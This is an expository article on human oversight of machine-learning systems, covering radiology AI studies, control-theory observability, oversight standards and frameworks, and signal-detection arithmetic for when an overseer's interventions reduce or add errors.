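# Human oversight of machine-learning systems: when an operator can tell that a model is unreliable and act on it

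## What does a person need in order to oversee a machine-learning system?

Human oversight of a machine-learning system means that a person watches the system and intervenes when its output is wrong or dangerous. To do this, the person must be able to observe what the system does, judge whether its output is right, and change the outcome in time. People have done similar work for decades with autopilots, nuclear plants and production lines. They now also oversee systems that help decide on diagnoses, job applications and loans, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk.

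For example, a patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and a CT scanner produces X-ray slices of the head. A model, which is a program trained on many earlier examples instead of given written rules, marks any region that looks like bleeding. The mark, or the lack of one, is the model's output. A radiologist then looks at the same slices and writes the report that the surgeons act on. She is the overseer, or operator, who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. The ground truth is the correct answer, in this case whether there is blood inside the skull. She can't check the output against it, because she has only the slices, the patient's notes and the model's marks. A later scan or an operation may reveal the truth, or it may never be known.

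Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, studied 67 Moscow hospitals that used three commercial AI products and showed the AI's result to radiologists. They drew 3,409 head scans at random from about 440,000, and two experts determined which ones showed a bleed. The AI products missed 45 of the 1,101 bleeds and raised a false alarm on 293 of the remaining scans. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had detected, and raised 4 false alarms.

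These results may show oversight working well, but they do not reveal how the AI changed the radiologists' reading. The radiologists were free to ignore the AI, and the study had no group reading without it. The experts who set the ground truth had also seen both verdicts, which could have swayed them. The authority to overrule wrong outputs also lets an overseer overrule correct ones. In each of the 12 missed bleeds, the AI had the right answer and the radiologist's report did not.

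Reliability is how often a model's outputs are correct on a stated kind of case under stated conditions, and the kind of case matters a good deal. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* reports that, on 495 scans of patients who had just had a clot removed from a brain artery, the software found 95.9% of bleeds but wrongly flagged 15.4% of the scans without one. Most of these false alarms arose where dead tissue, which looks dark on CT, lay next to tissue of ordinary brightness. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a comparison on 4,946 emergency scans from 2020, found that another product missed 12.4% of bleeds, with nearly half of the misses just under the vault of the skull. A radiologist needs to know this to look harder there, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show where the misses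 occur. The overseer's own reliability also depends on conditions. In the same comparison, the radiology reports missed 10.9% of bleeds, and 85% of those misses fell outside regular working hours. The software's errors take time even when the radiologist catches them. In one study covered by the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, a false flag added 1 minute 14 seconds to the median reading time.

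Suppose the model marks nothing, although a thin bright rim is visible on one of the slices, and the radiologist relies on the missing mark to conclude that nothing is there. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use an older formulation, in which people treat the machine's result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that the bias is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is rational to spend attention elsewhere when the tool is nearly always right. Improving the model can therefore weaken human oversight of it.

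### Seeing and steering in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, has exact versions of "can see" and "can change". It describes a system by its state, a list of n numbers that, together with whatever the operator does next, fixes how the system goes on. In the simplest case two equations suffice:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the operator's action, and y(t) is what the instruments show. The matrix A describes how the state changes without any action, B describes which parts of the state the action directly changes, and C determines which parts of the state the instruments show.

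A system is observable if a finite run of readings, together with a record of the actions taken, is enough to work out the state. The test is to stack the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ and to count the independent rows, a count that mathematicians call the rank. As *When control meets large language models* (2026) puts the condition, the system is observable if and only if this observability matrix has full rank:

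rank [C; CA; …; CAⁿ⁻¹] = n

(The semicolons separate rows.) Each further block represents the information that one more reading adds about the starting state. Full rank means that the readings together determine the starting state completely.

A system is controllable if some sequence of actions can bring it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. For this the columns count:

rank [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

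Each block of the matrix gives the effect of an operator's input on the state after a given number of steps. If the inputs cannot move the state in some direction, the matrix has less than full rank.

An example with two numbers shows that a system can pass one test and fail the other. Let x₁ be the quality of a deployed model's output, which a dashboard displays, and let x₂ be a hidden drift, the amount by which quality changes at every step. Set A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [1; 0] and C = [1 0]. Written out, the equations are:

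x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The dashboard never displays the drift, but the operator can calculate it from two readings, because CA = [1 1] and so the observability matrix, [1 0; 1 1], has rank 2. If quality is 90, the operator does nothing, and the next reading is 88, the drift is −2. If she had added 3 points in between, the second reading would have been 91, and the drift would again be 91 − 90 − 3 = −2.

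For controllability, B = [1; 0] and AB = [1; 0], so the two columns are identical and the rank is 1. The operator can hold quality at 90 by adding 2 points at every step, but she cannot change the drift, so quality starts to fall again when she stops. To change the drift, her action has to enter the system at a different point. With B = [0; 1], which one might read as access to retraining, the columns become [0; 1] and [1; 1], the rank is 2, and the operator can reach any combination of quality and drift in two steps. The radiologist is in the weaker position because she can correct every wrong report she sees but cannot stop the model from producing more.

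The test also assumes exact readings. If each reading may be off by 2 points in either direction, a fall from 90 to 88 in one step is compatible with any drift between −6 and +2 points per step, so the operator cannot tell whether the system is getting worse. With the same error, two readings taken ten steps apart determine the drift to within 0.4 points per step. The operator of a system that is observable in theory may therefore still have to wait for a useful estimate while bad outputs go out.

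No such test exists for a large neural network with a person watching it, because nobody can write down the matrices A, B and C for the pair. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) conclude from early work on control theory that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that designing controls that limit failures becomes impossible where the context changes or the scope of action is open.

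Researchers have applied parts of the theory to language models, which generate text piece by piece. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines controllability for these models using sequences of discrete text units instead of a continuous state. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they are generally observable unless they have a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), in which case different internal histories can lead to the same visible words. The experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now old and small. The rank conditions come closest to applying in Mamba, a design built around a state equation much like the one above, but *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes applying these concepts to large modern versions as a nascent field.

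More fundamentally, the analogy is limited because all this work concerns the inside of the model or the text it produces, whereas the radiologist wants to know whether there is blood in a patient's head. That fact is not a variable of the model, so even a perfect readout of every number inside the network would not settle it. The two concepts still apply to oversight, but more loosely and as matters of degree. Observability is how much of the system's relevant state an overseer can learn from what the system and its surroundings show. Controllability is how far her actions can move the system, or its effects, to an acceptable state.

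### From equations to working with machines

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), who study how people work with automation, proposed a similar pair of requirements in *How to make automated systems team players*. They observed that many joint systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with machines that communicate poorly. They asked designers to build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently once they recognise a need to. Requiring fluent redirection is more demanding than the rank condition, which is satisfied if some sequence of actions works, however awkward it is to carry out.

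Christoffersen and Woods had put "what it will do next" under observability. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) made it a separate requirement, predictability, in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people. A machine's actions should be predictable enough that others can rely on them when planning their own. They traced the idea to a 2004 list of challenges for automation by Klein and colleagues. They also widened observability to include the other party's ability to notice and interpret the signals, so a status light that nobody understands does not meet the requirement.

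Johnson and colleagues illustrate the three properties with a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of a science team working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out its commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also could not work out why it had made certain decisions. Some actions could be taken only by the robot, and the team had no authority over them. More data would have helped with part of this, but Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each property for the task rather than maximise any of them, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

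In April 2024 the two international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 8200, that turns such ideas into engineering guidance. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight and sets two conditions for it:

- The system can represent its states to a controller in such a way that the controller can control it.
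- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to change state.

The controller is an authorised human or another external agent who acts through control points, the parts of the interface where controls apply, such as a switch or a software function. A transfer of control hands those points from one controller to another but does not itself steer the system. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because a connection has failed.

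Control theory treats the ability to observe a system's state and the ability to change it as separate properties, whereas ISO/IEC include both in controllability. Under the ISO/IEC conditions, the two-state system above would be controllable for an operator who only has to keep quality up, but not for one who has to stop the drift.

ISO/IEC also distinguish safety from correctness. In their example, a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted a risk has failed to operate as specified but has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also work exactly as specified and still be unsafe, which an overseer who watches only for malfunctions would miss.

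Under the specification, designers should list the states of a system, make each one observable, for example through logs, and make sure that each lasts long enough for someone to test it and act on it. For deep learning, the method behind most current AI, ISO/IEC acknowledge that the list will stay incomplete. No one can determine all possible outputs of such a model in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". The overseer therefore has to deal with failures that the designers did not anticipate and could not build warnings for.

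### What the person has to bring

Both ISO/IEC conditions concern the machine, so a hospital could meet them and still assign an exhausted or indifferent person to oversee it. Sterz and colleagues start from the person instead, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and pass the problem on to the supplier. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work, or if her organisation ignores what she does by default.

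An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. She may be unsure about much of this as long as she knows enough to avert the risk.

An overseer needs self-control, which means that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. She can lose self-control through lack of sleep or tedious work. Sterz and colleagues describe someone whose job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person could not keep her mind from wandering.

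An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests their due weight. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system may have all the necessary power, knowledge and self-control and use them to rank applicants of colour lower. Ordinary conflicts between roles do less damage, as when a personnel manager must guard against unfairness but has also been told to invite only the strongest candidates. Accountability may make an overseer pay closer attention, but if she must file a report after every override, she may prefer to let a doubtful output pass.

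Sterz and colleagues understand moral responsibility as a combination of power, knowledge and self-control. It follows that an overseer who could not have known of an error, or could not have stopped it, is not responsible for the harm, even if her job description says she is. That is a useful test for employers who appoint an overseer mainly to have someone to blame. The definition is weaker as a test of whether oversight is good enough, because it depends on the words "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose, since different settings need different amounts.

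Langer, Dachselt and colleagues record in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, adopted the four conditions in the summer of 2025. A more detailed framework grew out of the seminar. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure effectiveness by how far oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. This measure has the advantage that one can in principle check it by comparing outcomes with and without the overseer.

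They treat monitoring as detecting a signal among noise and split it into three preconditions. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it, and she has to interpret it correctly. With the head scan, the slice showing the bleed might never load on the workstation, she might scroll past it, or she might see the bright patch and mistake it for a harmless calcification. The missed bleed looks the same in the hospital's statistics each time, but the remedy is different. The first failure calls for better software, the second for a better display or more time, and the third for more training.

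An overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation to intervene. The intervention must also be feasible at that moment, given the time, effort, cost and risk involved. For example, a radiologist who is certain that the AI's result is wrong may not be allowed to change a report that has already gone out. Even if she is allowed to, the patient may already be in surgery.

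Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into several layers. In real time, a radiologist overrides a single output. At the systemic layer, developers or safety officers watch results across many patients and can have the model retrained. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. This division addresses the problem in the two-state example, where the person who corrects today's quality cannot control the drift. Someone else must control it, and she needs a way to tell that person what she has seen.

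Researchers tried out a template based on the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, listing who makes each decision showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. The exercise tested whether the template is usable, but it would take an experiment to find out whether oversight designed with it catches more errors.

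The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Step | Johnson and colleagues | ISO/IEC | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Observability | System represents its states to the controller | Epistemic access, self-control (attention) | Information available and detected |
| Judging | Predictability, in part | No condition | Epistemic access | Information interpreted correctly |
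| Intervening | Directability | System accepts and executes instructions | Causal power, self-control, fitting intentions | Overseer able to act, intervention feasible |

Because of the gap in the middle row, a system can satisfy both ISO/IEC conditions, with clear displays and a working stop button, even if nobody overseeing it can tell whether its outputs are right.

### Oversight and control

Regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood think this is harmful because an organisation can then claim to have one when it has only the other. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, such as a hard limit on an infusion pump's dose, a sandbox, or a requirement that a person approve each action. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair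 them or give people reasons to avoid them next time. Examples include an audit of last month's logs and a patient's right to have a person review an automated decision.

Oversight and control overlap in what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, where a person monitors the system as it runs and her judgement triggers a control. The radiologist at her workstation fits this description, as does most of what Gaube and colleagues mean by real-time oversight. Manheim and Homewood admit that the boundary between oversight and control is partly a matter of choice. A factory line with a human quality inspector can be described as an automated process under oversight, or as a single system that includes a human control. They ask only that the organisation state which method it relies on, which risk that method addresses, and how it could fail.

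The distinction between oversight and control matters in practice because oversight without control cannot directly prevent anything. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer afterwards can sometimes reverse it. If a hospital discovers a missed bleed in an audit, it may be too late for that patient, though the hospital can still protect the next one. Control without human oversight requires someone to specify beforehand everything the system may and may not do. This works for a fuel injector, which runs too fast for a person to supervise anyway, but not for a model whose possible outputs no one can list.

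Manheim and Homewood hold that any form of oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. They give two reasons why a reviewer might miss one. She may have made a slip, in which case a second reviewer can help, or she may lack the understanding needed to recognise that kind of failure, in which case further review does not help.

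## How well must an overseer spot errors before oversight does any good?

An overseer who detects many of a model's failures can still make the results worse, because she will also reject some correct outputs. Whether she does more good than harm depends on how often she rejects wrong outputs, how often she rejects correct ones, and how often the model is wrong. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose describing her task with signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. In oversight, she has to pick out wrong outputs (the signal) from correct ones (the noise).

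### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. H alone doesn't show how well she spots errors, since someone who rejects every output has a hit rate of 100%.

Each output gives her some evidence that something is wrong, such as a bright patch that the model left unmarked. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she needs a cutoff above which she rejects. The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. H and F then determine two further quantities:

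d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion c is her cutoff's position, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means she wants more evidence before she rejects an output.

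An overseer who rejects 60% of the wrong outputs (H = 0.60) and 5% of the correct ones (F = 0.05) has z(H) = 0.25 and z(F) = −1.64, so d′ is about 1.90 and c about 0.70. A colleague who rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the correct ones has almost the same d′, 1.88, but a c of only 0.10. The colleague catches more errors because she rejects outputs more readily, not because she is better at recognising errors. If their results are poor, the two need different remedies. More time or a clearer display may raise d′, whereas a warning to be careful may only lower c.

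### When oversight reduces the number of errors

In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong output puts the right answer in its place, and rejecting a correct output puts in a wrong one. Let e be the model's error rate. After oversight, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs she let pass and the correct ones she overrode:

error rate after oversight = e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F

Oversight helps if this is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

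eH > (1 − e)F

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side the errors she adds.

Suppose the overseer with H = 0.60 and F = 0.05 checks 10,000 outputs of a model that is wrong 20% of the time. She corrects 1,200 of the 2,000 errors and spoils 400 of the 8,000 correct outputs, so 1,200 errors remain and the error rate falls to 12%. If the same overseer checks 10,000 outputs of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, she corrects 300 of the 500 errors but spoils 475 of the 9,500 correct outputs, and the error rate rises to 6.75%. She breaks even when the model's error rate is e = F/(H + F), or 7.7%, and any model with a lower error rate would do better without her.

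The overseer must do better on tasks with more than two possible answers, because she can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. If she finds the right replacement only four times out of five, the break-even point rises to 9.4%.

Her mistake with the better model is to have kept her old cutoff. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best one. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, she should reject an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. That ratio is 4 for the first model and 19 for the second. As a criterion it is:

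best c = ln[(1 − e)/e] / d′

This comes to 0.73 for the first model, close to the 0.70 she was using, and 1.55 for the second. If she moves her cutoff to 1.55, she rejects only 0.6% of the correct outputs, but also only 27% of the wrong ones, and the error rate falls from 5% to about 4.2%.

The table shows the same overseer, with a d′ of 1.9, using the best criterion for each of three models.

| Model's error rate | H | F | Error rate after oversight | Share of the model's errors that pass |
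|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 41% |
| 5% | 27% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 73% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% | 0.97% | 93% |

In this theory, an overseer who uses the best criterion never makes matters worse, because she leaves doubtful cases alone. But she improves a good model's results very little. To halve the errors of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, she would need a d′ of about 2.8. With that sensitivity, she could reject 88% of wrong outputs while overriding 5% of correct ones, compared with the 60% she rejects now at the same false override rate.

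A less accurate person can in principle still improve a more accurate model. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and questions whether the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a doctor whose errors are unrelated to the tool's, the result depends on when she overrides it. If she does so whenever she disagrees, the combined error rate is her own, 20%. If she does so only when her evidence passes the threshold that minimizes errors, the error rate falls from the tool's 10% to about 8.2%. This requires her to accept the tool's answer in most of the cases where she disagrees, which is hard to ask of a doctor. The gain also shrinks if the cases that confuse the tool confuse her too.

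Some overseers do far better than this. In the Moscow head scans described earlier, the AI products were wrong on 338 of 3,409 scans, or 9.9%. The radiologists' reports were wrong on 16. Twelve of those were missed bleeds that the AI had got right, so at most 4 of the AI's 338 errors remained in the reports. That implies a hit rate of at least 98.8% and a false override rate of at most 0.5%, though the earlier caveat about the experts' ground truth still applies. The radiologists could also read every scan themselves, so they had more to go on than the AI's answer.

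### When one mistake costs more than the other

A missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may cost no more than a second look. Suppose that letting a wrong output pass does k times as much harm as overriding a correct one. The condition for benefit becomes:

k·eH > (1 − e)F

The overseer who raised the second model's error rate to 6.75% meets this condition when k exceeds 1.6. If k is 10, the model alone causes 5,000 units of harm in 10,000 outputs (500 errors at 10 units each). Her oversight roughly halves the harm to 2,475 units (200 missed errors at 10 units each and 475 false overrides at 1 unit each), even though it raises the number of errors from 500 to 675.

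The best criterion also changes, because she should divide the ratio (1 − e)/e by k, the harm of a missed error relative to that of a false override. For the 5% model with k = 10, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and she should now reject 73% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. More than a tenth of her final answers will be wrong, over twice the model's own rate. A manager who judged her by accuracy would tell her to stop, even though the harm is 54% lower than without her. If a false override is instead twice as harmful as a missed error, the best criterion lets about 83% of the errors pass.

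She often needs two cutoffs for the same model. When the model reports no bleed, letting an error pass means missing a bleed, while a needless override only adds a false alarm, so k is large and she should intervene on weak evidence. When the model reports a bleed, the consequences are reversed, and she should want strong evidence before deleting the mark. The chance that the model is wrong may also differ between the two answers. Douer and Meyer account for this by recalculating the cutoff from the chance of a real problem after an alarm and after silence.

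None of this determines k. A hospital, its patients and its insurer may weigh a missed bleed differently and so disagree about whether the same overseer does any good.

### What experiments with people and AI have found

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in units of standard deviation. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

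The average combines two opposite effects. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but when the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). These results are directly relevant to oversight because in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

One of the pooled studies shows the split especially well because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying images of birds, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%. Human involvement therefore raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31% for reviews and lowered it to 10% for birds. If the people judging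 reviews rejected half of the AI's wrong answers, they must also have rejected about 24% of its correct ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost performance in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and oversight mostly consists of such choices. For tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to rule out zero.

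These figures are averages over very different experiments with widely varying results. Many participants were students or online workers doing laboratory tasks. The comparison also uses each study's own performance measure. Where that measure was plain accuracy, an overseer who accepted many false alarms to prevent a few grave errors would appear to make performance worse.

The experiments in the earlier review predate most work with generative AI, which produces text and images instead of only classifying. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems with 420 papers, almost none of them from that review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different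 parts of the task, but this result was exploratory.

That second estimate deserves caution despite the number of papers behind it, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and humans checked 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as a sanity check and want larger independent audits. Still, the two estimates agree in direction, which is notable because they come from nearly separate sets of studies.

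A laboratory experiment by Douer and Meyer shows in more detail how people go wrong. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them a classification system's verdict. The experimenters set the sensitivity available to each participant at either 1.0 or 2.3 by controlling how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each participant worked with two classification systems, one with a sensitivity of 1.0 and the other with a sensitivity of 2.3.

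| Sensitivity available to the person | System's sensitivity | Best possible together | Achieved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Pairs with equal abilities scored above either partner's nominal sensitivity, and unequal pairs scored below the stronger partner's. Weak inspectors with the strong system would have scored higher by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. They used a stricter cutoff when the light was green than when it was red, but their cutoffs differed by 2.0, and the best difference was 3.9. The third row is harder to interpret because nobody in the experiment worked without a system, so one can't tell whether the strong inspectors would have reached 2.3 alone.

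In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers several reasons for this pattern, which researchers have also found in baggage screening and face matching. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. People also underestimate a system's accuracy even after seeing the statistics, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. Each of these would make an overseer reject the system's output too readily. The problem is her criterion for rejecting an output, so telling her the model's error rate for the kind of case in front of her might help more than training her to spot errors. However, people often struggle to use probabilities, according to the article.

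### How much of the outcome is the person's?

If the best overseer of a good model seldom intervenes, it is fair to ask how far the results are hers at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, answer with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

Ent(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has 0. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no output and X the final decision, which the person makes. Her causal responsibility is:

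Resp = Ent(X | Y) / Ent(X)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the final decision once the model's output is known. The overseer's responsibility is 0 if she always follows the model, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are independent of the model's output.

Suppose the 5% model answers yes half the time and its overseer rejects both answers equally often, so that Ent(X) is 1 bit. With H = 0.60 and F = 0.05, she rejects 7.75% of all outputs and her responsibility is 0.39. With the best criterion for equal costs, she rejects about 2% and her responsibility is 0.14. Her responsibility is nearly three times as high in the first case, where she makes the results worse. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 1. The measure captures how much a person influences the outcome, but H, F and the costs are also needed to judge whether that influence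 is any good.

Douer and Meyer calculated how much responsibility an operator has when she can overrule a weapon system that classifies objects as targets. They assumed that she is rational, knows how good the system is, and has information of her own that is uncorrelated with the system's. Her responsibility falls below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than double hers, and is close to zero when it is three times hers. It rises again, to between 40% and 50%, if she weighs the costs so differently from the designers that her criterion is over ten times stricter or laxer than the system's.

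These calculations give the same result whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only abort one. However, the model leaves out time, which is where one would expect the two arrangements to differ. It also overestimates how rational operators are, at least when weak operators work with strong systems. In the rectangle experiment, such participants would have had a responsibility of 12% if they had acted rationally, but they had 46% because they relied on themselves too much.

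Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule to keep a human in the loop can give someone a duty without giving her matching influence. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about blame through philosophical argument. Douer and Meyer, however, use entropy to measure average influence, which a designer can calculate before anything goes wrong.

After an accident, investigators need to judge a single decision, but entropy can't be calculated for one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses the example of UBS, a bank that in 2011 reported losing over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. That outcome may have been unfair if such systems often raise false alarms.

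They propose two measures. For the first, investigators work out what a person should have believed from her own information, from the system's, and from both together. The closer the combined belief is to the one from the system alone, the smaller her share in it. The second measure rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

U is the expected utility of an action, meaning the average value of its possible results. The score is 1 if she chose the best available action and falls toward 0 as her choice gets worse. Someone who sensibly ignored an alarm can therefore score 1 even if the alarm proved true. The score depends on the scale of the utilities, so results from two inquiries are comparable only if both use the same scale.

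### Planted errors, and what rarity does

An organisation that wants to apply the benefit condition needs to know H and F, and ordinary work seldom reveals them. If the overseer and the model both miss a bleed, nobody may ever notice. Airport security addresses this problem with threat image projection. During a screener's normal work, software inserts the X-ray image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If she flags it, the software records a hit and displays a message that it was a test; otherwise it records a miss.

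An overseer's employer could test her the same way, by inserting model outputs known to be wrong and counting how many she rejects. To estimate F, it could add old cases in which the model is now known to have been right, or have a second person review a sample of the outputs she overrode and the ones she accepted. A hospital would also need a safeguard that withdraws each planted error before anyone uses it to treat a patient.

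H, the share of errors an overseer catches, is fairly easy to estimate by planting errors. If she catches 60 of 100, her true hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Collecting 100 natural errors from a model that is wrong 1% of the time would mean establishing the truth for about 10,000 outputs. F, the share of correct outputs she overrides, is harder to estimate. With that model and a hit rate of 60%, she reduces the number of errors only if F is below 0.6%. In a test with 200 correct outputs, a single override puts F at 0.5%, so such a test is too small to distinguish a useful overseer from a harmful one.

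The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. An overseer who easily catches crude fakes may still miss a faint bleed under the top of the skull that the model also misses.

Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. As the table of three models showed, even an overseer who never tires misses more errors when they are rare if she uses the best criterion. If her attention fades over a long run of correct outputs, she would miss still more. Her overrides are also less often right when errors are rare. With H = 0.60 and F = 0.05, three in four are right when the model errs 20% of the time, fewer than two in five at an error rate of 5%, and about one in nine at 1%. If she learns how her overrides turned out, she has good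 reason to make fewer.

Suppose the employer plants enough errors in the work of the model that errs 1% of the time that 3% of what the overseer sees is wrong. If she adapts her criterion to that rate, treating misses and false overrides as equally bad, her hit rate rises from 7% to 19%. Her false overrides rise too, and the final error rate on the real outputs is about 1.08%, slightly worse than with no overseer. Planting errors to keep people alert therefore makes sense where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in screening luggage for bombs. Elsewhere, it may be better to plant errors only for short periods of measurement.

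### Errors without an agreed answer

Measuring H and F requires someone to eventually determine which outputs were wrong. This is possible in principle for a bleed, but it may not be for an unfair decision, since people disagree about what fairness requires. The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that it will be hard to prove that this bias occurred in a given case, partly because the unbiased true outcome is difficult or impossible to identify for many decisions. The Act also gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable.

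Langer and colleagues reply that signal detection still applies once someone has chosen a standard of fairness, because an overseer then has a hit rate and a false override rate relative to that standard. A hiring tool that invites 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women is unfair if the standard is equal invitation rates. If the standard is equal treatment of equally qualified applicants, whether the tool is fair depends on who applied. An overseer who applied one of these standards perfectly would look error-prone when measured by the other. Signal detection theory can't settle which standard is right, but an employer who uses it has to name one before claiming that its overseers catch unfair decisions.

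In the hiring example, the unfairness lies in the pattern of decisions, so any single rejection need not be an error. Gaube and colleagues therefore place the monitoring of fairness between groups in longer-term oversight, where someone examines many decisions together. The overseer then accepts or rejects a month of decisions instead of the decision on one applicant. This removes the need for a true answer in each case, but it leaves far fewer units from which to estimate H and F, and applicants in the first bad month will already have received their decisions by the time the overseer reviews them.

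Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. The In-Mind article mentions transparency and the chance to contest a decision, which can matter to a rejected applicant even if the reviewer has no better access to the truth than the model. An employer who makes this argument has to show that the reviewer can explain the decision and change it. The article also warns that a person's presence can make people trust an AI system more even when she adds nothing.

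## When does a model's stated confidence show that it is unreliable?

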